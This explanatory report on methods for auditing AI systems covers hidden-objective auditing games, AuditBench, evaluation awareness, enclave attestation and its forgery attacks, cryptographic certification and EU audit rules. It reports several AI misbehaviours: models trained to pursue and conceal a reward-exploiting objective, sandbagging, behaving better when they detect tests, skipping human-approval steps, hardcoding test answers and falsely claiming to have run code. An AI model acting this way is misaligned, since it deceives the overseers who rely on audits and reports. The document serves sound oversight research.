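Developers use a version of this test themselves. For some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Mythos 5, trained not to refuse. But in a sample of 1,700 of its transcripts, Anthropic still found six in which the reasoning discussed whether to refuse and two in which it described holding back some effort. A fine-tuned model that fails at a dangerous task may therefore still be able to do it.

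None of these methods requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which she sends her analysis to the developer's servers and gets back the results. The developer has to restrict some requests, because certain combinations of activations and weights would let her reconstruct the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred evaluations at the developer's site but considered them unfeasible at the time.

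### Four teams look for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful different kinds of access are to auditors. The researchers secretly gave a model an unwanted objective and asked four teams to find it.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an AI system that scores answers as a human judge might. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and found that it also exploited the other five. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it "believed" reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

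Three teams succeeded, meaning they attributed one odd behaviour (ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself) to the reward model's flaws and listed more than 90% of those flaws.

| Team | Access | Method that worked | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilling and sparse autoencoder | 31 |
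| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries through an API | None | Not found after more than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researcher on team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one connected with flaws in reward models. The training texts that activated this feature revealed the secret.

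Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Team 3 started answers with a fake private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and the team planned to search the training data for those terms. But it found the invented documents slightly sooner by searching for a made-up name that happened to recur in them.

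The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and team 4 had neither, so their success cannot be attributed to the weights alone. Team 3 used its weights only to ask the model questions. Each successful team found some of the invented documents in the training data, though these made up only one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the main collection, or about 450. Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to team 1's sentence would also have found them. For some other prompts, the sparse autoencoder worked where the search failed.

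Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, although its task was possible in principle. The model could list all 52 flaws when asked directly about the Oxford study, but the team never learned of the study.

The game was also easier for teams with the data because the documents stated the secret outright. A real model could pick up an unwanted objective from thousands of examples that never mention it. The four teams also differed in more than access. They varied in size and background, and only the losing team came entirely from outside Anthropic.

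### AuditBench

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and ran it on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They produced each behaviour in four ways, training the model on either example conversations or documents about the behaviour, then giving it weaker or stronger training not to confess.

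The agent could always chat with the model as an ordinary user might. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs access to activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | No | 58.0% |
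| Automated user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent itself | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the format of a conversation. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work there. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in at least 14 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. None of the tools that used activations helped.

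Those tools did better on models trained with documents and the weaker secrecy training, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words. But it found the bias in 15 runs with automated text completion and in 15 with prefilling. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools that used activations made the agent slightly worse on average.

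### Why the two experiments point different ways

The team that could only query the model lost the auditing game, but tools that only queried the model did best in AuditBench. These results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because neither experiment was a simple comparison between querying a model and having access to its weights.

The game mainly measured the value of training data, which the AuditBench agent never had. Egler and colleagues, whose auditing agent tried to catch malicious fine-tunes, also found the training examples far more useful than questions alone.

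In AuditBench, the tools that helped the agent were mostly those that automated its work. Prefilling added nothing when the agent had to think up the opening words itself, but it was valuable when a second model wrote many varied openings and returned all the results. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a list of clues that it still had to interpret. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, the list pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of such clues.

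The goals also differed. A human team had to explain the cause of a behaviour, while the agent only had to name the behaviour. People can often spot odd behaviour without knowing its cause.

The three winning tools are called "black-box", but they all need control over the exact text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Someone testing the benefits assistant through its app doesn't have that control, so her position is closer to that of the agent with only chat access, which failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

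Neither result establishes how hard it would be to audit a real model with a hidden objective. The AuditBench behaviours came from short, narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training. Even so, on models trained with example conversations and the stronger secrecy training, average success was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another game from 2025 in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

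### Models that recognise tests

Weight access also helps auditors address evaluation awareness in ways that prompting cannot. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that an input comes from a test, whether or not its answer mentions this. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit results can be misleading even when the provider is honest.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an early measurement by Needham and colleagues (2025), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, compared with 0.92 for people. The score is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. More recently, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all conventional tests correctly in the OpenAI experiment with replayed conversations, and Anthropic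 reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the example of a simulated hospital where a machine was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. Mythos 5 described this in its reasoning as "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour for the test might be, and decided to raise the alarm without interfering.

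A model can also register a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic measured awareness in three ways:

- *Probes* compared the model's activations with directions like v above, one of which came from text about an agent that behaves differently when observed.
- *Natural language autoencoders*, which translate activations into written descriptions, showed how often the descriptions mentioned a test.
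- *Follow-up questions* asked the model how likely it was that the conversation had been artificial.

All three measures found high awareness across Anthropic's automated tests of the model's behaviour. Awareness was lowest in tests built from employees' real programming sessions. The probes gave similar results for those tests and real use, but the written descriptions and follow-up questions still showed markedly more awareness in the tests. The measures agreed only weakly. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be poor measures.

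Anthropic then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It ran the model on 200 test scenarios, most of them likely to make the model mention a test, and subtracted each of three directions from its activations. The change was small enough that it barely affected the quality of the model's writing. As a control, Anthropic did the same with five irrelevant directions, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

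Subtracting the direction for behaving differently when observed had the clearest effect. The model mentioned tests significantly less often and misbehaved significantly more. In particular, it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify and skipped steps that needed human approval. It often still noted the problem in its reasoning but went ahead. The other two directions had weaker and less consistent effects. Self-preservation and help with weapons stayed rare throughout.

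So some of the model's good behaviour in tests may depend on recognising that it is being tested, though it's hard to tell how much. The control directions had comparable or smaller effects on misbehaviour, which suggests that part of the increase could come simply from disturbing the activations. Anthropic describes the increases as modest and remains fairly confident in its assessment, partly because earlier Claude models behaved in real use much as its tests had predicted.

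Awareness of being graded can affect style as well. In some programming exercises used to train Mythos 5, the model's activations contained signs that it was anticipating a grader. When Anthropic suppressed these signs, the model was less likely to announce that it had followed instructions or to present trivial choices as judgement calls. The signs were much weaker in real programming sessions at Anthropic, so users may see a slightly different style from the one that training rewarded.

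More realistic tests would help only up to a point, because some scenarios, such as an assistant receiving an order to buy nuclear material, look suspicious however well they are designed. Such a test may still predict the model's behaviour if a real emergency would look equally suspicious to it, but Anthropic has no comparable real cases to check this against.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The second objection also applies to Mythos 5, since Claude Mythos Preview conducted the tests in the suppression experiment.

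Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 gives an example of what activations can add. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively in its own trial runs. It had no way to run the game. The written description of its activations at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session". An auditor who saw only the answer could have caught the false claim by checking which tools the model had, but the activations suggested that it was more than a careless mistake. However, Anthropic mostly examined conversations that its monitoring of behaviour had already flagged, so the method explained known problems more than it found new ones.

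### Authorising a use instead of a mechanism

Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internals is useful, but consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition for deployment. A certificate authorises someone to use a system for a purpose, and even a complete explanation of how the system works would not show that anyone is watching the results or can stop the system when it fails.

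Konrad and colleagues mainly compare AI systems with human experts. A surgeon can operate without anyone having a theory of how her brain works, because she has passed exams, works within a defined role and is liable for her mistakes, and a regulator can withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues want AI deployments to meet six conditions of this kind: a stated use, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. A deployment that missed any one of them would not be authorised, however well it met the others.

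Some evidence supports their view. One clinical experiment they cite found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect a hazard from a model's activations and how well the model's answers reflected that hazard. Knowing what a model represents is evidently not enough to make the model act on it. Performance also varies between similar tasks. Consultants who used AI did better on many assignments, but on one beyond the AI's demonstrated abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. An audit of the benefits assistant's advice on reporting a job would therefore not justify using the assistant to calculate repayments, however much anyone knew about its weights.

 

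For the benefits certificate, this argument is largely convincing, because caseworkers can grade the advice and a claimant who loses money can appeal. One wrong answer does limited harm, and the office can correct or withdraw the assistant if errors accumulate. Access to the weights would mainly help explain those errors.

The comparison with surgeons is weaker because a provider can replace a certified model overnight and keep its name, whereas the surgeon who passed the exams is the one who operates. It is also weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic, as with help in making a weapon, because monitoring would then come too late. Monitoring works only if someone does it, and Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US had a forward-looking study of their performance after release.

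They also concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. So they disagree less than the two titles suggest with Casper and colleagues, who argue that access to weights allows closer scrutiny but don't ask for a full explanation of a model before anyone uses it.

### What the weights leave out

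Tlaie and Farrell argue that access to a model's internals can reveal harmful abilities regardless of how a company deploys it. This helps when the worry is a stolen model, but it limits what such access can certify about a service, because the weights are only one component of the service and two products with the same weights can behave differently.

Anthropic repeated its behavioural tests of Fable 5.1 with the safety classifiers switched on. The results were slightly worse on several measures because the classifiers handed some conversations to an older, less well-behaved model. An auditor could not have learned this from Fable 5.1's weights alone.

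No current method can determine all of a model's behaviour from its weights. Probes find concepts that someone thought to look for, and gradient searches find failures that someone has defined. If neither finds a problem, the auditor has learned something about those concepts and failures, but she can't conclude that the model has no other problems.

She also has to know that the weights she studied are the ones used to answer claimants. The developer would have to give her access to its copy, and the contractor might have added an adapter that this copy lacks. Even a thorough examination of a file on her own computer can't show her what the server has loaded.

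## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

Hardware attestation can show that the answers claimants receive came from the weights an auditor studied. A provider can also prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a result, without revealing the model.

### How a server shows what it has loaded

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check which software is running in a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. Suppose the benefits assistant runs in one. Before the claimant's app sends her question, four things happen:

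1. *Measurement.* As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. *Signature.* The chip signs this measurement with a secret key that should never leave it. The signed statement also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created.
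3. *Comparison.* The app verifies the signature and looks for the measurement on a list of approved values, which the auditor might publish.
4. *Encrypted channel.* If both checks succeed, the app encrypts the question with the enclave's key, so only the software it has just checked should be able to read it.

Model weights are usually too large to include in the software that the hardware measures at startup. The enclave's software receives them later, hashes them and puts the hash in a second signed statement.

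The claimant has to trust whoever controls the signing key, because that key can sign any measurement. She also has to trust whoever approved the list. A hash is useful only if someone has examined the software it identifies, so the auditor should publish the build instructions and let others confirm that they produce the same hash.

### Running the audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestation to link an audit to every later answer. Their scheme has three stages.

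In the optional *preparation* step, the provider loads its full model into an enclave, which quantizes the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This helps when the audit enclave has too little memory for the full model.

In the *audit*, the provider uploads its model and the auditor uploads her questions and grading code, all encrypted, so neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to a single overall result. That statement goes into a public log.

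For inference, a new enclave fetches the audit record, loads the provider's model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record. Each answer then comes with a signature covering the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result. A claimant who loses money could use the signature to show a regulator that the advice she received came from the audited model.

The preparation stage is the weakest step because the signed statement proves that one model is a quantized version of the other, but not that they behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the quantized version and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. Rounding can change individual answers, so a certificate with a 1% ceiling shouldn't rely on that approximation.

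Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4-bit precision, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves used ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models. The prototype received 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
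| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on a safety test | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, mostly because it ran the model without a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the processor that had no enclave. The enclave itself slowed the model by only 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. The lower accuracy comes from the reduced precision and a smaller context size.

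For the benefits assistant, the enclave's speed would be a bigger problem than its price. If the assistant gives 50,000 answers a month of 200 tokens each, the computing would cost $580 in the enclave and $12 on the GPU. An office could afford the $580, but each answer would take nearly two minutes to appear in the enclave, compared with one second on the GPU.

Some newer GPUs have built-in confidential computing, which should remove most of that delay. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that the overhead on such GPUs could be as low as fivefold, but they hadn't built that version. In 2025, they wrote that the technology didn't yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models require.

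### What the signature leaves out

The signature covers only what the hardware measured. If the contractor puts the audited model in an enclave but keeps its router and output filter on an ordinary server, the router can still send questions in Polish to a cheaper model elsewhere. The claimant's app could detect that those answers have no valid signature, but the contractor also writes the app and might not have it check.

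The enclave signs the model's draft, which correctly explains an exception for people who work under sixteen hours, and the filter then deletes the exception. The app will find a mismatch if it compares the signature with the text on the screen, but the contractor's server will find none if it makes the comparison before the filter runs.

The contractor can also add instructions to the question without invalidating the signature. The signature records the full text that reached the model, including the contractor's system prompt, but doesn't show that anyone approved it. For example, the contractor could tell the model to keep its answers to one sentence, and every answer would still carry a valid signature from the audited model.

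Moving the router, prompts, filters and rulebook into the enclave and measuring them all could remedy this, but any edit would then change the measurement. A new benefit rate, for example, would need a newly approved measurement on the day it took effect. A workable compromise might be to measure the program that loads the rulebook, instead of the rulebook itself, and have that program accept only editions signed by a named official. The claimant's phone would still be outside the enclave, so it could still display text incorrectly.

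Even when everything is measured, attestation establishes only which model and code are running, not whether they behave well. If the audited model gives one claimant in ten the wrong advice that she needn't report her job, the signature on that advice is still valid. If the measured code routes Polish queries to a weaker model, an auditor who approved the hash without reading the code has approved that routing too. Running a model in an enclave also doesn't make it any harder for the model to detect tests.

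Attestation can rule out one kind of manipulated audit, in which the provider secretly serves the auditor and the claimant different models. It does so if both connect to enclaves with the same measurement and the measured software doesn't treat them differently.

### Attestation in services people use

Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their design with that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends requests only to servers that attest to running software Apple has published for inspection. Meta's Private Processing also uses attested servers, for AI features in WhatsApp.

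Both services use attestation mainly for privacy. It lets a user's device check which software will handle her data, so that the company shouldn't be able to read the data. It doesn't show whether the model passed an audit or gives good answers.

Even the privacy claim is in doubt. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert an attested connection so that the user's device verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

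For the benefits assistant, a diversion like this would expose the claimant's question. But if every answer needs its own signature, the diversion alone shouldn't let the compromised server pass off fake advice as audited, because the server would still have to get each signature from a genuine enclave.

### Forged attestations

All of this assumes that the signing key stays secret and that the chip signs true measurements. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers used cheap equipment to undermine both assumptions:

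- *Battering RAM* compromised remote attestation on servers with an older type of memory, using a device that cost $50. According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel, AMD and Arm replied that physical attacks were outside the threats their products were designed to resist.
- *TEE.fail* extended the problem to newer memory, with equipment that cost under $1,000 according to CyberInsider. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some attestation keys from fully updated machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations.
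- *DDRop* made Intel's system sign a false measurement, so that a machine with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the cost of the parts at $159. Their device also interferes with protected machines on AMD hardware. They told Intel and AMD before publishing.

Nvidia's GPUs are affected too because they depend on the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that a protected virtual machine on that processor holds the code and data before they reach the GPU, and also configures the GPU. SecurityWeek reported that attackers who steal attestation keys from the processor can compromise Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads with no protection.

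These attacks require physical access to the server and control of its software, which someone with a key to the server room could get without much difficulty. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to an article quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

The chipmakers' position is easier to accept for a bank that rents a server from a reputable cloud company than for an audit, where the provider under examination might cheat and may own the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and that fixing the weakness behind the two 2025 attacks requires new hardware inside the processor. For now, it matters who runs the machine. A large AI developer could fit a device to a machine in its own data centre, while the benefits contractor's engineers can't easily get in to do so if it rents an enclave from a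 cloud company.

Guards don't help against attacks that use software alone. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that whoever controls the software hosting AMD's protected machines could forge valid attestation reports for them. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers this attack and another that exposes data. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used software to extract the root secret behind attestation from an older AMD server chip. An update might prevent further extraction, but it can't erase existing copies of the secret.

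An auditor can depend less on any one chipmaker by running the same audit on several makers' hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. A provider would then have to defeat the security of every maker's hardware to forge a result, but the model and the questions would be only as secret as the weakest hardware allows. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose adding separate devices that monitor network traffic or power use, along with interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They expect both the chip features and the separate devices to remain possible to circumvent until research has made substantial progress.

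For now, attestation protects well against honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model. It is also reasonable evidence about a provider that doesn't control the servers it uses, but weaker evidence about a determined provider that runs its own.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The cryptographic route doesn't rely on a chip to keep a secret. It starts with a commitment, which the provider computes from its model *h* and a random string ρ:

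com = Commit(*h*; ρ)

The provider publishes the result. It reveals nothing about the model, and the provider can't later find a different model that fits it.

The provider can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show the committed model's score on the auditor's test without revealing the weights. After the audit, it can attach a similar proof to each answer to show that the same model produced it. This rules out swapping the model after certification, even if the provider is dishonest and owns every machine.

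*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a provider can pass every check and still deploy a terrible model. The proof covers only the test cases. If the provider sees them before it commits, it can build its training data around them.

The benefits office uses a model to decide whether to pay or hold claims. Suppose the provider gets the auditor's 1,000 test claims in advance and trains the model to decide those correctly and hold nearly everything else, including claims that differ only slightly from the test cases. The provider then commits to this model and honestly proves that it scores well on the test.

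In their experiments, Luck and colleagues could certify a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on new data from the same source. They could also make the gap between men and women close to zero in the audit and close to its maximum in use. Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reliably detect this manipulation, because the provider could add extra copies of the audit data until the two looked alike.

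Of the nine published certification schemes examined, six were at least partly vulnerable. The descriptions of three of those six lack details needed to settle whether the schemes are vulnerable, but propose using public test data, which a provider would know in advance. The cryptography was sound in every case. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

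The solution is to change the order of events:

1. *Commit.* The provider commits to its model.
2. *Sample.* The auditor draws *n* new test cases at random and sends them to the provider.
3. *Prove.* The provider proves that the committed model's error rate on those cases is at most *t* + δ, where *t* is the target and δ is a margin for chance.

A model that passes has a true error rate of at most *t* + 2δ, except with a probability of at most

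2e^(−2*n*δ²)

The same formula limits the chance that a model that meets the target fails. Both risks are below 0.1% with 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, or with 40,000 cases and a margin of one point.

Those margins are far too wide for a certificate with a 1% ceiling. A target of 0.5% with a margin of 0.25 points would fit, but the formula then requires about 608,000 cases. The formula is very conservative when errors are rare, and an ordinary sample-size calculation gives roughly 11,000 cases for the same two risks.

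The test cases also have to be new each time, since the provider sees them during the audit. An enclave, by contrast, keeps the test cases encrypted, so the auditor can reuse them as long as the enclave is secure. But they have to be private to begin with. The Attestable Audits prototype used public benchmarks, and a provider could have trained its model on those before the enclave started.

Advice is harder to handle than a yes-or-no decision because no formula can determine whether an answer is seriously wrong. The provider would have to prove that the committed model wrote each answer and then show the answers to the caseworkers.

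Proofs also take a lot of computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, and Luck and colleagues note that the computing required typically grows with the number of test cases. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the answer, proving 11,000 answers for one audit would take as much computing as 11 million ordinary answers, the number the benefits assistant gives in 18 years. For large language models, proving a small random sample of answers is more realistic.

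Like attestation, a proof covers only the model's original answer if a filter later edits it.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

Luck and colleagues make the provider commit to a model before it sees the test. Godinot and colleagues let the provider see a large pool of possible test cases but hide which ones the audit uses. They do this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry.

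Suppose the auditor and the benefits office agree on a pool of 2,000 claims. The office runs its model on all of them and makes a cryptographic commitment to the table of decisions. The auditor then looks up 400 of the decisions. The office can't tell which 400, and the auditor learns nothing about the decisions on the other 1,600 claims.

This takes little computation for yes-or-no decisions. In the tests cited for the method, one lookup took about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte table and 3.6 seconds in an eight-gigabyte table.

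It also makes a disparity harder to hide, but mostly by adding uncertainty. An office that knew the 400 claims could bring the 15-point gap from the earlier example within the tolerance by changing 20 decisions, or 5%. Doing the same across the whole pool would take 100 changes out of 2,000, also 5%, so the auditor would have the same chance of catching a changed decision with a known-answer query.

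What has changed is that the office can no longer be sure of passing. The gap among the hidden 400 will be a little above or below the gap in the pool, so an office that aims exactly for the tolerance will fail about half the time. To pass more reliably, it has to make the gap smaller than the rules require. If β is the risk of failure it accepts, Godinot and colleagues prove that an extra reduction of

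√(2 ln(4/β) / *n*_min)

is enough, where *n*_min is the number of audited claims from the smaller group. For a 5% risk and 200 claims, this is 21 points, more than the whole gap. They assume that a provider in this position would remove the gap completely. The office would have to change 150 decisions, and 20 known-answer queries would catch it 71% of the time, up from 56%.

For the model that predicts reoffending, the number of changes rises from 39 to 156, in a pool twice the size of the audit. With 50 known-answer queries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. But the theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and fewer would do. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, about 94 changes would let the provider pass 80% of the time, the pass rate assumed in the paper. The chance of detection would then be only about 75%, a modest improvement on 68%.

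Hiding the selection of questions does little to make an accuracy audit more reliable, because the benefits contractor could answer all 2,000 questions in a pool with its best model and then use a cheaper one for claimants. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can adjust its answers across the whole pool. A stronger design would let the auditor send encrypted questions directly to the committed model, but they consider the extra computing and communication a serious obstacle.

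### Rerunning answers after delivery

An auditor can check answers that claimants have already received, rather than set a test. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose this for a network in which strangers rent out their GPUs and might save money by running a smaller model than the customer paid for.

Before each job, the parties sign a record of the settings and hashes of the model and the question. Afterwards they log a signed receipt with a hash of the answer. A new random number becomes public only after the logging deadline. Anyone can combine it with a receipt to get a value between 0 and 1, and if that value is below the published audit rate, an auditor reruns the job and compares the results.

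The provider can't improve its behaviour for the audit because nobody knows until after delivery which answers the auditor will check. The operator can't exempt providers it favours because anyone can recompute the selection.

If a share *s* of answers comes from the wrong model and a rerun exposes a wrong answer with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one in *n* reruns is

1 − (1 − *sd*)^*n*

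With *d* at 90%, an auditor of the benefits assistant would need the following numbers of reruns:

| Share of answers from another model | Reruns for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32 |
| 5% | 66 |
| 1% | 332 |
| 0.1% | 3,328 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many questions the assistant handles. They compare well with statistical tests on text alone, which can miss a 5% substitution most of the time even with 200 requests. The auditor also doesn't have to pose as a claimant or think to ask in Polish, since the log already contains real questions in Polish.

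The audit depends on how well the auditor can compare two runs, because honest runs on different hardware can produce different text. Suppose the comparison wrongly flags 1% of honest reruns. In 332 reruns, an honest provider would get about three flags, and one that substituted 1% of its answers would get six or seven. The auditor could easily confuse the two. Comparison is simplest when both runs use the same type of hardware and always pick the most likely token. If the service samples at random, the log must also include the random numbers it used.

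Lin and Zhang care less about catching every cheat than about making cheating unprofitable. In their network, a worker's recent earnings stay on hold, and a worker who gets caught loses them. If *E* is the amount on hold, *g* the gain from cheating on one job and *p* the chance that an auditor reruns it, cheating doesn't pay when

*pdE* ≥ *g*

With a week's earnings on hold, a detection rate of 90% and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 reruns per worker per day are enough to deter cheating, however many jobs the worker does. If honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false accusations, the comparison's false-alarm rate must not exceed 0.9%. Above that limit, no audit frequency will both deter cheats and keep honest workers.

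A few reruns can be enough to deter cheating without showing whether it happens. Suppose the benefits contractor saves one cent on each answer it gives with a cheaper model and would forfeit $10,000 if caught. By this formula, rerunning one in 900,000 answers, or one every 18 months, is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a contractor that miscalculated, or didn't expect the office to collect the money, could give claimants worse advice throughout that time. A certifier who wants to know what the service is doing should use the table instead.

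Reruns also raise practical problems. The auditor needs the weights and an archived copy of every prompt, filter and rulebook edition. Without the archived copies, she would be checking only the model. The operator has to keep claimants' questions until the checks are over, which is sensitive when they concern disability or debt. Lin and Zhang would restrict access to the questions and delete them afterwards. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

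Finally, the auditor can't select an answer that never reached the log. The claimant's app could address this by keeping a signed receipt for each answer. If the contractor left her conversation out of the log, the receipt on her phone would prove it.

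## What the rules let auditors see and when a certificate lapses

Most audit methods that go beyond asking the system questions need material that only the provider has, such as logs, weights or signed receipts. The law determines whether an auditor has a right to see this material and whether a certificate stays valid after the service next changes.

The broadest rules are in the EU's AI Act. The United States has no general federal audit requirement, and Congress was still considering bills in late 2026, so the rules there come from cities and states. (China's sampling standard is unusual in setting a pass mark for the answers themselves.)

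| Regime | What the check covers | Who checks | What calls for a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk systems | The system and the provider's procedures | The provider | A substantial modification |
| EU, some biometric systems | The same | A notified body, meaning an assessor that a government has approved | Any change that could affect compliance |
| EU, general-purpose models | The model | The European Commission | Nothing fixed; the Commission decides |
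| New York City | A hiring tool's results | An independent auditor | The passing of a year |
| California | The developer's published safety framework and reports | No outsider has to | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report |

### Self-assessment in the EU

The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and decisions about public benefits. The model that pays or holds claims would probably fall under Annex III. The assistant is harder to classify because it only answers questions. Suppose the office is in the EU and the assistant does count as high-risk.

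Its contractor would have some time to prepare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 did not change (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

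Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years without an assessment. The exemption gives the contractor a reason to delay a redesign or to classify the changes as insignificant.

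Once the duties apply, the provider has to show that its system meets requirements for accuracy, documentation and human oversight, among others. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, so the contractor would assess its own assistant, and no outsider would have to test it before launch.

Regulators get involved later. National authorities can see the documentation and the training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess the system and have exhausted checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. If one company makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office usually takes over from the national authority. The Omnibus lets the Office order access to the system, inspect premises, copy files, question staff and require the operator to keep its records. A company that resists can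 face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

These powers would be enough for most of a pipeline inspection, including tracing one answer in Polish back to its routing rule. But a regulator needs some reason to inspect this assistant rather than any of thousands of other systems.

### When an assessor can reach the weights

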